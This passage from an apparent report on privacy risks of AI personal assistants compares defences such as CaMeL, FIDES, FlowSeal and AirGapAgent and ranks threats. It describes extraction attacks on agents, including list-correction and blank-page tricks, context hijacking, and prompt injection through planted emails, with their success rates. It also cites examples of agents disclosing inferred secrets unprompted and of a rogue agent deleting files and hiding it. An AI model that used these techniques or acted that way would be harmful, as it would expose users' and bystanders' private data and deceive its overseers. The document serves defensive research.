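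Instructions to consider whether each disclosure was necessary reduced the success rate from 67% to 44% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 28% to 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The assistants had no way to check whether a provider needed what it asked for. A real assistant might do better because it could look up an insurer's published requirements or ask its user.

GPT-5 judged the results, including its own. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged them instead, GPT-5's rate fell to 82%, while most of the others barely changed. The figures suggest that an assistant needs limits on what it tells other agents, even when they ask politely. They don't predict how often an assistant will leak information while making an ordinary booking, because the models all date from 2025 or earlier and every outside agent was trying to extract something.

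### Secrets that appear only in combination

Even an assistant that judges every message correctly can reveal a secret over several messages. Suppose Ruth is about to accept the job at the larger firm and hasn't told her clients. Over two weeks, her assistant sends Priya's assistant three messages:

| Message | Why it seems acceptable | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "Ruth is at 40 Dock Street until 3 on Tuesday, so please call after that." | It helps to arrange a call | She is visiting a client |
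| "Please send all comments on the drawings by March 27." | It sets a deadline | The project has a schedule |
| "From April, Sam will answer questions about the project." | It gives Priya a contact | Ruth is busy with other work |

Priya's assistant looks up 40 Dock Street and finds the offices of a large architecture firm. It can now guess that Ruth is moving there in April. A filter that checked each message separately would have allowed all three.

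Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, define this kind of leak by three conditions. The conclusion is sensitive, no single piece of information supports it, and some combination of two or more pieces does. If $O$ is the set of pieces, $I$ the user's instruction and $S$ the secret, the last two conditions are

$$(I,\{o_i\})\nvdash S \ \text{ for every } o_i\in O, \qquad (I,M)\vdash S \ \text{ for some } M\subseteq O,\ |M|\ge 2,$$

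where $\vdash$ means "supports with high confidence".

In the experiments, the assistant itself combines the pieces of information, without an attacker. In one example, involving an expense report, the assistant reads a restaurant charge, a calendar entry for the lunch, a contact card showing that the guest recruits for a competitor, and a search about non-compete clauses. It then tells the user's manager that the user may be looking for another job.

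In a test on 1,000 constructed cases, six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, completed 98.0% of the tasks and stated or clearly implied the secret in 88.6%. Leakage rose from 78.7% when the secret depended on two tool results to 93.4% when it depended on five. Privacy instructions barely helped unless the model also reasoned before answering, and even the best combination leaked in 69.8% of cases. Extra training reduced one model's leakage from 78.4% to 64.8% on a separate set of cases, with little effect on task completion.

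These rates are high partly by design. Every tool result the task required also contained a piece of the secret, so a model couldn't do the job without reading every piece. The score also counts any answer that includes the secret, whoever would receive it, so it measures how readily models state conclusions nobody requested rather than how often real secrets reach the wrong person.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) concludes that least privilege has to cover whole workflows and what an agent can infer, as well as individual tool calls. Ruth's assistant may have good reasons to read her calendar, contacts and search history separately, but no reason to combine them for an expense report.

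In Ruth's case, an outsider combines the information. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) studies this threat with several agents that each hold part of the data. In one example, the first agent can match customer numbers to names, the second knows what each customer bought, and the third has insurance claims. An attacker who questions all three learns that John bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition, which suggests that he is worried about his heart.

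The researchers used 119 scenarios, with both harmful and harmless combinations, and gave the attacker a correct plan. The ranges cover Qwen3-32B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, the models defending the data.

| Defence | Harmful combinations stopped | Harmless combinations completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 31% to 71% | 64% to 69% |
| Each agent estimates what the questioner knows and wants | 89% to 97% | 53% to 62% |
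| The agents share their records and vote, and one objection is enough to refuse | 87% to 90% | 66% to 70% |

With ordinary reasoning, Qwen3-32B stopped 31.1% of harmful combinations, but 31.1% of harmless ones also failed, so it apparently couldn't tell them apart. Voting gave the best balance for Gemini, but it requires the agents to share records of who asked them what. A booking company and Priya's provider are unlikely to do that, and the shared records would be another collection of personal data to protect.

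Ruth's assistant sent all three messages, so it could check each new one against those it had already sent. Patil and colleagues tested a similar defence by giving each agent its past questions and a list of sensitive combinations. With this defence, GPT-5 stopped 92% of harmful combinations, but Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped only 39% and Qwen3-32B 30%. The defence also depends on someone writing the list in advance, and few people would think to include the combination of an address, a deadline and a colleague's name.

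## Controls that limit where data can go

Most of the protections described so far depend on a language model to detect that a disclosure would be wrong. Some designers instead leave the decision to ordinary code that runs outside the model, checks each tool call before it is sent, and applies the same rule however an outsider words a request.

Shim and colleagues provide good evidence for doing this. They took a prompt that gave a model strict steps to follow whenever someone requested personal information. It had to verify who was asking, ask the person concerned for consent, and wait for an answer. Two known attacks extracted at most 3% of the sensitive items. The researchers then tried three new attacks, none of which used prompt injection:

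- An outsider shared a page with a blank section for the assistant to complete. This extracted 52% of the items.
- An outsider listed true and false facts about someone and asked the assistant to delete the errors. Whatever remained was true, which revealed 76%.
- An email asked for a one-word reply, while a shared page asked for the details. This extracted 44%.

The model treated these as ordinary office work, so it never started the checks. Someone who wanted to know Tom's diagnosis could send Ruth's assistant a list of six illnesses and ask it to correct the list.

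### Permitted readers

Information-flow control labels data and blocks any step that would send it to a party the label does not allow. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes labelling each item the agent reads, carrying the labels over to anything made from those items, and checking them before each tool call.

For privacy, the most useful label is a set of permitted readers. If the assistant writes a text from items $x_1,\dots,x_n$, only people in every item's set may read it:

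$$R(\text{text})=R(x_1)\cap\dots\cap R(x_n).$$

The code sends a message only if every recipient is in the resulting set of permitted readers. Suppose Ruth and Priya may read the agenda, only Ruth may read the entry for her cardiology appointment, and Ruth and Tom may read Tom's message about his chemotherapy.

| What the assistant writes | Permitted readers | May it go to Priya? |
|---|---|---|
| The agenda | {Ruth, Priya} | Yes |
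| The agenda, plus a line about the appointment | {Ruth, Priya} ∩ {Ruth} = {Ruth} | No |
| The agenda, plus a line about Tom's illness | {Ruth, Priya} ∩ {Ruth, Tom} = {Ruth} | No |
| A note about Tom's treatment | {Ruth, Tom} | No, but it may go to Tom |

The code doesn't have to classify chemotherapy as a sensitive subject, and it returns the same result whether the model made a mistake or followed a hidden instruction.

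A label can also stay with data in memory. If the assistant's note about Ruth's Thursdays had kept the label {Ruth}, then six weeks later the code would have blocked the email that mentioned cardiology. Lahjouji and Colaco conclude that information-flow control is the only mechanism in their survey that covers both secrets revealed by combining data and secrets inferred across sessions.

However, the rule applies to a combination of facts only if at least one of them was restricted. If Priya is allowed to read where Ruth will be on Tuesday, when comments are due, and who will answer questions starting in April, she is allowed to read all three together. The code would not detect that the combination reveals Ruth's new job.

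The rule also blocks messages that Ruth wants to send. The assistant chose "Wednesday at 12.30" by reading a calendar that only Ruth may read, so a strict check would stop the invitation. Designers handle such cases with declassification, which means deliberately relaxing a label. For example, a short program could extract Ruth's free times from the calendar and let anyone she is meeting read them. Telling the restaurant about Priya's allergy would require a similar exception.

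Many systems also label data as trusted or untrusted. Text made from both kinds counts as untrusted, and a rule can prevent untrusted text from triggering an email or a payment.

This is difficult in an ordinary agent loop because the software can't easily tell which of the items the model has read influenced a particular sentence. The safe assumption is that all of them did. Once Ruth's assistant has read 40 emails from 23 people, everything it writes has the label {Ruth}, and it can't send even the agenda.

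### CaMeL plans before it reads

CaMeL, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, avoids this by keeping retrieved data away from the model that makes the plan. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. The planning model sees only the user's request and turns it into a short program in a restricted version of Python. For Ruth's lunch, the program might contain these steps:

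1. Find Priya's recent emails.
2. Have a second model extract her free days and her address.
3. Compare the days with Ruth's calendar.
4. Book a table.
5. Email the agenda to Priya's address.

The second model reads the emails but can't call tools. A program called an interpreter runs the plan and tracks where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks those records against the security rules. Hidden instructions in an email can't add a step, because the plan was complete before any model read the email.

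A planted email could still change a value. If the second model takes Priya's address from one, the attacker can substitute his own. CaMeL's designers found this flaw in the Dual LLM pattern, a similar pair of models that Willison proposed in 2023. CaMeL's interpreter records that the address came from an email, so it can require Ruth's approval unless she already trusts that address. The attacker could still make the second model report the wrong free day, which would disrupt the lunch plans without exposing any data.

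Researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with prompt injection attacks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, who introduced CaMeL, report that it completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

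Planning in advance works less well for a request such as "deal with whatever Priya needs", because the right steps depend on emails the planning model can't see. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a more flexible design in which the model that reads untrusted data can still call tools, but the data's labels restrict which calls it can make.

CaMeL could also protect Ruth from one of her providers. The second model's task is easier, so that model could be small enough to run on her own computer. The company that runs the planning model would then never receive Tom's email.

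### FIDES hides data behind placeholders

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that keeps the agent loop. Its planning model can see tool results, except for any part with a stricter label than the text it is already working from. The software stores that part separately and shows the model a placeholder. The model can use the placeholder in a request to send the contents to Priya without reading them, and the software checks the label before sending anything.

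When the next step depends on the hidden data, the planning model can query an isolated model that has no tools and must answer in a fixed form. For example, if the question is whether Priya has accepted Wednesday, the isolated model can only answer yes or no. One bit is too little to contain a hidden instruction, so a rule can allow the planning model to see the answer.

FIDES can enforce two main rules: an action with serious consequences must not result from untrusted text, and data may go only to permitted readers. The first rule blocks prompt injection. The second limits what an attacker could obtain if an injection succeeded.

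Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, mostly with GPT-4o. Without rules, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. With the rules, none succeeded against either the ordinary agent or FIDES, once they had removed cases that the benchmark misjudged. The rules therefore provided the security, and the placeholders mainly helped the agent stay useful. The table shows how many tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking.

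| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks on average than an ordinary agent under the same rules. But its average was only 50%, far below the 84% for an agent with no rules. The advantage over the ordinary agent grew to 16 points with o1, a reasoning model that used the placeholders better. The models tested are now old, so a current one would probably lose less performance under the rules.

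A better model can't complete every task, because the rules block some by design. For example, several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is what an attacker would want an agent to do.

These results provide little evidence about accidental over-disclosure. AgentDojo's attacks are injections, and the tests used placeholders only for untrusted data, not for confidential data. The results don't show how often FIDES could finish a task like Ruth's while keeping her appointment out of the email.

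### FlowSeal checks every outgoing call

Shim and colleagues designed FlowSeal, published in September 2026, for requests that contain no injection at all. It doesn't separate planning from untrusted data. One model still reads an outsider's messages and decides what to do, but code intercepts every tool call:

1. Before the assistant starts, the user or the software registers sensitive records, noting whom each one concerns and who may receive it. Email headers and sharing settings can supply much of this.
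2. When a tool returns one of these records, the code notes that the assistant has read it.
3. When the assistant tries to write or share something, the code looks up the destination. It allows trusted recipients and blocks those on a blacklist.
4. For anyone else, a separate language model compares the proposed text with the protected records and answers "safe" or "blocked". It sees none of the conversation, so an outsider can't argue with it.

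The researchers prove that protected information can't reach an unauthorised recipient unless this content checker makes a mistake. The code guarantees that the check runs, but not that its result is correct.

Across eight kinds of attack, agents using FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of sensitive items. The request to delete errors from a list, which had revealed 76% of sensitive items, revealed 2.3% with FlowSeal. In a small test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the same attack extracted nothing from an agent using FlowSeal, but 35% from one using PrivacyChecker, the method described earlier in which a model lists and judges each flow.

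Both task completion and data protection depend heavily on the content checker. When the researchers replaced it with a rule that blocked every unknown recipient, the assistant completed none of its ordinary tasks. With a rule that allowed every unknown recipient, the shared-page attack extracted 25%.

With the checker in place, FlowSeal completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, close to the 75.9% of the best prompt-based defence, but those tasks required no sensitive information. In another test, someone had a legitimate reason to ask for a protected record, and the person it concerned would have agreed to share it. FlowSeal delivered the record only 32.7% of the time, compared with 61% to 86% for the other defences. It asked for consent less often, so it missed many chances to share the record properly. This test is more relevant to Ruth's assistant, which has to share personal data to do most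 of its work.

FlowSeal is unusual in that it lets bystanders decide whether an assistant can share records about them. Tom, not Ruth, would decide whether her assistant could pass on his diagnosis.

Shim and colleagues leave prompt injection to other defences, so FlowSeal doesn't replace CaMeL or FIDES. Costa and colleagues describe FIDES as using ordinary code to check the rules, whereas Shim and colleagues write that it leaves enforcement to the language model but did not test it. It is therefore unclear how well FIDES would resist the attacks Shim and colleagues used.

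### AirGapAgent cuts the data down first

A model can't reveal data it never received. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea with two models. The first, the minimiser, receives the user's task and data before any outsider has sent a message, and selects what the task requires. The second talks to the outsider but receives only that selection. ToolMinimize, by contrast, trims the data in each outgoing tool call.

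AirGapAgent protects against context hijacking, in which an outsider invents circumstances that seem to justify a disclosure. In one example, the outsider tells an agent booking a restaurant that aliens have invaded and will attack unless it reveals the user's age. A Google Gemini Ultra agent with access to all the user's data withheld 94% of private items normally but only 45% under attack. AirGapAgent withheld 97% under attack.

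This protection made the agent less useful. Under attack, AirGapAgent shared 87% of the information needed for its tasks, compared with 98% for the ordinary agent, and the gap was similar without an attack. If an honest outsider needs something the minimiser left out, as when a doctor asks about exercise, the agent can refer the request to the user.

The minimiser needs a clear description of the task. When the researchers gave it only a general category such as "schedule", instead of "book a table at the restaurant for dinner", the share of private items withheld from ordinary questions fell from 97% to 69%. This is a serious weakness because people often give assistants vague instructions.

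The data were also much tidier than a mailbox. Each of the 20 invented users had a profile with 26 labelled fields, and the researchers assumed that nobody had tampered with it. Ruth's mailbox contains emails from strangers, so an instruction planted in one of them could reach the minimiser. In AgentSandbox, the later design with temporary agents, Zhang and colleagues add a firewall with fixed rules that checks everything a temporary agent sends or receives. This helps if the minimiser selects the wrong data.

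### Who writes the labels

Every design that uses labels depends on the labels being correct. Costa and colleagues infer an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, and acknowledge that someone may since have shared it more widely. Their method is a sensible default for Tom's message but less suitable for a calendar entry, which may list only Ruth even though she would happily tell a colleague about it.

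A set of readers also can't express the terms on which someone shared information. If Tom had copied Priya on his email, the code would let the assistant discuss his illness with her in a message about drawings.

Missing labels can be worse than imprecise ones. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) warns that the experimental version of FIDES, released for developers in May 2026, treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. A developer who forgot to label a mailbox connector would leave every email unprotected. Microsoft is asking developers whether the default should be stricter, and for personal data it should be.

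Later work has made labelling easier. GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol can now label files from private repositories as private. Microsoft has also found a way to send labels through the protocol's general metadata fields and hopes to agree on a standard. Such labelling helps most when a service's sharing settings are already accurate.

A label also stops protecting data once an outside company has received it. Like earlier systems of this kind, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) assumes that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy.

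### Labels that spread

Researchers call it label creep when labels accumulate until an agent can send almost nothing. *APPA* (2026) proves that this kind of label can only become stricter as an agent reads more.

Dividing the work among several agents can limit the spread of sensitive labels, which might lead a strict policy to block tool calls. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated thousands of tasks without using a language model and measured the share of tool calls that added a sensitive label or took place under one. Passing everything through a central coordinator spread labels further than letting agents communicate directly. Keeping the sensitive tools with a few agents also helped. For example, one agent could have Ruth's medical calendar and another her client email.

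Using more agents also reduced the spread, but the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. Even the ideal layout did not stop labels from spreading, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need declassification.

Another approach is to estimate which inputs influenced an output and keep only their labels. In a test with a small model, *Sightline* (2026) removed 50% of label creep with a miss rate of 3.9%, where a miss means removing a label that should have stayed. This is progress, but it replaces a firm rule with an estimate. Declassification also risks exposing private data. *APPA* lets trusted programs relax labels, and a program that relaxes one too far can let private data pass a check that would otherwise have stopped it.

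### Leaks through timing and choice of action

Suppose Ruth tells her assistant, "If the hospital says I need surgery, tell Priya that Sam is taking over." The message about Sam contains no medical information, but if Priya knows about the instruction, she can infer from the message that the hospital said Ruth needs surgery.

FIDES doesn't prevent this, because it guarantees only what Costa and colleagues call explicit secrecy, which covers data that passes directly into a message but not what an observer learns from the agent's choice of action. The guarantee also doesn't cover timing or the size of network packets. CaMeL has related gaps. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that features of Python, such as the way errors can redirect a program, make strong guarantees about information flow difficult. For example, a plan that stops whenever a private value is missing reveals that the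 value is missing.

*SPA* (2026) closes part of this gap by labelling the path through a plan. Any step that depends on the hospital's letter inherits the letter's restrictions, so the code would block the message about Sam. Costa and colleagues thought full protection of this kind was too restrictive, because it would block nearly every outside action after an agent had read something private. Ruth would then have to approve the message herself, even though she had asked for it. Labelling the path also does not hide how long a task takes.

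### Exceptions and tired users

All these systems eventually need someone to approve an exception. The CaMeL paper warns that users must write and maintain its rules, and that frequent requests can lead people to approve everything. Willison worries about any design that requires ordinary users to think about security policies, because he finds them hard himself. The earlier evidence on permission prompts suggests that a tired user can undo a guarantee with a single approval.

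Labels can at least make requests for the user's approval rarer and clearer. Microsoft's approach is to ask the user before an action reveals information to someone who didn't already have access, and to show what would be shared and with whom. For example, Ruth could answer the question "Tell the restaurant about Priya's allergy?" Microsoft admits that its experimental release doesn't yet explain its requests this well.

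Planning can further reduce the number of approval requests. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes recent work in which agents considered labels when choosing their steps, and needed fewer approvals without completing fewer tasks. For Ruth's lunch, such an agent could search only for Priya's emails. It could then answer Priya without asking for approval, because the label would be {Ruth, Priya}.

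## Which threats to put first

No provider can build every control described so far at once, and most of these controls make an assistant slower or less useful. An analyst therefore has to decide which threats to deal with first. Published lists of threats describe in detail what can go wrong, but few estimate how often it happens or how much it matters.

### Ninety-eight threats in one assistant

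In March 2026, Liao and colleagues at KU Leuven and a Huawei research centre in Munich published a study of which privacy threats are new with generative AI. They worked from the research literature and practical cases.

The literature review covered 58 papers. Some came from a search of leading conferences on security, privacy and machine learning for papers from 2023 to 2026 whose abstracts mentioned privacy and either language models or generative models. Others came from recent surveys or were influential papers picked by hand.

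For the practical side, they applied LINDDUN to a human resources chatbot and found 127 threats. Combining these with the literature, they added nine characteristics to LINDDUN's threat trees, in three of its seven types:

- Data disclosure gained two. One covers data inside a model from which someone can reconstruct the original text, and the other covers false personal data that a model makes up.
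- Unawareness and unintervenability gained five. Four concern the difficulty of seeing, correcting or erasing personal data that a model learned in training or invented. The fifth covers interference with personal decisions, as when a chatbot pushes someone to leave a partner.
- Non-compliance gained two, for the EU's AI Act and for AI standards.

They then tested the extended trees on an agentic assistant that books travel, orders food, writes messages and remembers its user's preferences. They found 98 threats, only nine of which depended on one of the new characteristics. The trees needed no further additions, although the researchers wrote 36 new examples for them.

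The 91% of threats that are old may not make up 91% of the danger. The researchers did not rank the threats, so the nine new ones could together be more serious than the other 89. They also left out parts of the assistant that they had already analysed in the chatbot. An old type of threat can also arise in a new way. When Ruth's assistant mentioned cardiology to Priya, that was ordinary data disclosure, but a conventional calendar program would never have written the sentence.

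Savaliya, Aufschläger and colleagues write in *PriMod4AI* that LINDDUN doesn't cover attacks on a trained model, such as membership inference, in which someone works out whether a person's data was in the training set. Liao and colleagues put membership inference under LINDDUN's "detecting" category, so the disagreement is partly about classification. But an analyst working from such a broad category may not think to look for the attack. This gap matters more to a provider that trains on users' emails than to a company that buys a finished assistant.

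### Where researchers have looked

Liao and colleagues sorted the literature into six attacker models, according to who leaks data to whom. The examples from Ruth's case are additions.

| Direction of the leak | What happens | Example | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to system | The system collects or infers more than it should from a user's input | The provider infers an illness from Ruth's requests | 13% |
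| System to user | A user gets training data, hidden instructions or other people's data out of the model | A stranger makes the model repeat an email from its training data | 45% |
| Original training to later training | A company that adapts a model recovers data from its original training | A firm adapting the provider's model recovers Ruth's email | 13% |
| System to agent | A compromised model takes data from the application that uses it | A model with a hidden backdoor collects Ruth's files | 4% |
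| Agent to system | An agent exposes data to tools, other agents or attackers | The assistant tells a booking service about Tom | 13% |
| Residual | Someone recovers data from computations that several parties share | Another customer on the same server recovers part of Ruth's request | 24% |

The shares add up to 112%. The third one looks like a slip, because the study cites only two papers for that model, or about 3% of the total.

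Most of the threats in the example of Ruth's lunch are leaks from an agent to outside systems, which eight papers cover. Leaks from the system to a user are covered by 26 papers, 19 of which concern a model's original training data rather than the contents of a user's mailbox. An analyst who divided her time in proportion to the literature would spend about three times as long on leaks to users as on leaks to outside systems.

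The search probably exaggerated the gap. The researchers acknowledge that their keywords could miss papers about "AI agents" or "data exfiltration", and they excluded many security attacks and benchmarks. But Mireshghallah and Li found a similar imbalance in a much larger sample. One likely reason is that anyone can test what a public model has memorised, while few researchers can study real people's mailboxes. Since a flow with no papers about it may still be dangerous, an analyst should find threats by going through the data flow diagram, and use the literature to learn how each one works.

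### Outcomes, causes and controls

Lahjouji and Colaco list six kinds of disclosure and four causes, and mark which causes can produce each kind.

| Outcome | Prompt injection | Memory poisoning | Excess permission | Compromised agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent states private data in its answer | Yes | Unlikely | Yes | Unlikely |
| Data leaks in an intermediate step, such as a search query | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
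| The structure of a data store reveals something, such as a folder's name | Yes | Unlikely | Yes | Unlikely |
| Someone infers an unstated fact from a response | Unlikely | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Several acceptable responses reveal a secret in combination | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data goes to the wrong recipient, for the wrong purpose or without consent | Yes | Unlikely | Yes | Yes |

Excess permission is the only cause that can produce all six outcomes. Each cause has a matching control. Runtime checks and information-flow control address prompt injection, and least privilege addresses excess permission. Separating memories and recording their sources addresses poisoning, and information-flow control over messages addresses a compromised agent.

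Another table matches nine controls to the outcomes. Access control is mature, but it doesn't protect against inference or combination, because someone can draw a conclusion from data they were allowed to see. Differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics so that they reveal little about any one person, helps with inference and combination but not with the other four outcomes. No control is enough by itself, so a team has to choose several that cover each other's gaps.

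The ratings in the controls table generally assume an honest-but-curious party. A control that works against a curious provider may fail against an agent that an attacker has taken over.

A bigger gap is that the four causes don't include bad judgement by the model. Nobody was attacking when Ruth's assistant told Priya about the cardiology appointment. Excess permission explains why the assistant had access to the appointment, but not why it disclosed it. An analyst using these tables should add a fifth cause for mistakes by the model.

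### The AEPD and OWASP lists

The AEPD divides threats by whether the processing is authorised. Authorised processing can cause harm even when the law permits what the agent is doing. The guide has 15 headings for these threats, including poor access policies, excessive retention, shared memory and profiling of the agent's users. Unauthorised processing uses data without a legal basis, valid consent or permission. It has only three headings: prompt injection, failures of outside services and illicit access to memory.

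The number of headings doesn't measure importance, since the prompt injection heading alone contains 12 kinds of attack. The division also differs from the usual one between accidents and attacks. For example, the AEPD puts "model leakage" under authorised processing, although it can involve someone deliberately piecing together a secret from the answers to harmless-looking questions. Tom's exposure belongs there too, because the guide gives third parties' data in emails as an example of what a poor access policy exposes.

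OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of software security risks, published a list for agentic applications in December 2025. More than 100 experts contributed, according to OWASP (2025). *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) connects most of the entries to real incidents, including EchoLeak for the first. The definitions below follow *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), with examples for Ruth added.

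| Entry | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | Planted text changes what the agent is trying to do | A stranger's email makes the assistant collect health information |
| 2. Tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully | An attacker's request makes it email the whole project file |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | An agent inherits more authority than it should have | An agent that looks for restaurants also gets access to Ruth's mailbox |
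| 4. Supply chain vulnerabilities | An outside component is malicious or altered | A booking tool secretly copies everything it receives |
| 5. Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | A web page gets it to run a script that uploads files |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | False information changes later behaviour | A planted preference sends Ruth's documents to a stranger |
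| 7. Insecure communication between agents | Someone forges, alters or replays messages | An attacker poses as Priya's assistant |
| 8. Cascading failures | One fault spreads through connected agents | A false cancellation undoes the booking, the invitation and the taxi |
| 9. Exploitation of human trust | A convincing explanation leads a person to approve something harmful | The assistant says that it has verified a new address, and Ruth approves it |
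| 10. Rogue agents | An agent departs from its purpose | The assistant deletes a project folder and hides the fact |

Lahjouji and Colaco, the AEPD and OWASP all include prompt injection, poisoned memory and excess permission. They differ most on harm that occurs without an attacker. None of OWASP's ten entries covers an assistant that tells someone too much, harm to bystanders, or what the provider keeps. This is reasonable in a security list, but a team that uses only that list would miss much of the harm to Tom. The AEPD covers these matters at length, although it writes for organisations. Lahjouji and Colaco pay the most attention to inference and combination.

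### Six candidates for first place

People who argue over the biggest threat are often comparing different kinds of things. Prompt injection is a cause, and excess permission is a condition that makes many causes worse. Over-disclosure is an outcome. Bystanders are people who suffer harm, the provider is a recipient of data, and combination is a way secrets are revealed. If a stranger's hidden instructions make the assistant send Tom's diagnosis to an outside server, most of these descriptions apply to the same event. The choice of priority still matters because it affects how a team spends its time.

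Security practitioners generally put injection first. It again leads OWASP's separate list for language model applications, published in August 2026. ReversingLabs reports that practitioners' votes made up three-quarters of that ranking and data on 6,639 classified incidents made up the rest. On incidents alone, injection would not have reached the top ten. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports OWASP's explanation that teams fight injection so hard that few clear cases reach public databases. This is plausible but difficult to test, because the count would also be low if attacks were rare. A better reason to worry about injection is that an attacker can search a mailbox for the most damaging data, whereas a careless assistant leaks whatever data it happens to be handling.

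The same list supports prioritising excess permission. "Excessive agency", which covers unnecessary functions, permissions and autonomy, rose from sixth place to third. Lahjouji and Colaco call access control the primary control because it limits exposure before any leak can occur. Dave Hayes of the software company FusionAuth told ReversingLabs that if a fooled agent can reach only one record, "you've turned a breach into a log entry". Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, objects that restricting agents also makes them worse at finding and repairing their own security gaps. His objection has some force for agents that maintain software, but an assistant doesn't need access to Tom's email to make such repairs.

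Over-disclosure is the strongest candidate for the most frequent threat, since it needs no attacker and can happen during any task. Lahjouji and Colaco name inappropriate sharing as the dominant outcome for personal assistants. OWASP's incident data also supports ranking disclosure near the top. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), sensitive information disclosure, in second place, is the only entry for which votes and incident data fully match. However, that entry includes attacks as well as accidents, and many accidental disclosures do little harm.

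The argument for prioritising bystanders is about fairness, since Ruth can accept a risk for herself but not for Tom. An analyst should therefore count harm to Tom at least as heavily as harm to Ruth, and shouldn't treat her consent as reducing his risk. An engineer can't tell from this argument which part of the system to change.

The argument for putting the provider first is that it holds data from every user, so a single failure or change of policy could affect millions of people. But a provider is a known company that regulators can fine and customers can leave, unlike an anonymous attacker. Strong contracts and short data retention therefore reduce this risk more than they reduce the others.

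Combination and inference have the fewest suitable controls, and the available ones are the least mature. Research on these threats may therefore be unusually valuable. But a neglected threat isn't necessarily a large one, and a provider releasing a product next month can use only controls that already exist.

### Why benchmark rates are not field rates

A ranking needs some idea of how often each threat occurs, and benchmarks seem to supply it. But the leak rates of 24% to 40% that Ngong and colleagues found, for instance, come from scenarios that each had a secret within easy reach. If $q$ is the share of ordinary tasks in which a comparable secret is within reach, a rough estimate of the rate in daily use is

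$$r_{\text{field}}=q\times r_{\text{benchmark}}.$$

If $q$ is between 2% and 12%, the field rate is about 0.5% to 5%. The benchmark didn't measure $q$, so the range for $q$ is an assumption, and it would be different for a doctor and a student.

The rate could also differ in real use for other reasons. For example, it could be lower because users sometimes correct a draft, or higher because a real mailbox holds more secrets than a test case.

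Incident records have the opposite weakness, because they contain only cases that somebody noticed and reported. Priya is unlikely to report an email that revealed too much. OWASP drew its incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, which are more likely to record a software flaw than a tactless message.

### A ranking for Ruth

We can still use rough numbers to find out which assumptions matter. Suppose Ruth gives her assistant between 50 and 200 tasks like the lunch in a year. A simple score for each threat is

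$$\text{score}=n\times p\times s\times k,$$

where $n$ is the number of opportunities in a year, $p$ is the chance of a disclosure each time, $s$ is the average severity for each person affected, and $k$ is the number of people.

The severity scale is a judgement. A score of 1 means a brief embarrassment, 10 means lasting damage to a relationship or a business, and 100 means losing a job or being in physical danger. A detail that a company stores and probably nobody reads scores 0.1. The AEPD's guide offers some help with such judgements. Its criteria for whether an automated decision significantly affects someone include whether the effect changes the person's circumstances or choices, lasts a long time, or leads to exclusion or discrimination.

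In the table, † marks a range supported by some evidence. All the other inputs are assumptions. The middle score is the square root of the product of the lowest and highest scores, which suits ranges this wide.

| Threat | Opportunities | Chance | Severity | People | Score | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A search or booking company gets an unnecessary detail | 50–200 | 10–80%† | 0.1–1 | 1–2 | 0.5–320 | 12.6 |
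| A contact gets one in a message | 50–200 | 0.5–5%† | 1–10 | 1–2 | 0.25–200 | 7.1 |
| Several messages together reveal a secret | 1–5 | 1–20% | 10–100 | 1–2 | 0.1–200 | 4.5 |
| Hidden instructions send data to a stranger | 1–10 | 0.1–5%† | 10–100 | 1–23† | 0.01–1,150 | 3.4 |
| The provider's copies reach an outsider | 1 | 0.1–2% | 0.1–10 | 100–1,000 | 0.01–200 | 1.4 |

The first chance range is based loosely on *ToolMinimize*, and the second comes from the calculation above. The top of the range for hidden instructions is close to the 4.7% success rate of a single attack in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5. The 23 people are those whose emails the lunch search retrieved. Excess permission has no row because it raises every threat's score. Bystanders appear in the people column.

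At the middle values, small leaks to search and booking companies come first and the provider comes last. But the first score is only nine times the last, while even the narrowest range covers a factor of more than 600. The order is therefore very weak, and changing one assumption at a time shows how easily it breaks:

- If a detail in a company's records does a tenth as much harm as assumed, leaks to search and booking companies fall from first place to last.
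- If attackers practise until hidden instructions work ten times as often, injection rises from fourth place to first.
- If Ruth uses the assistant half as much, messages to contacts fall from second place to third, behind secrets that several messages reveal.
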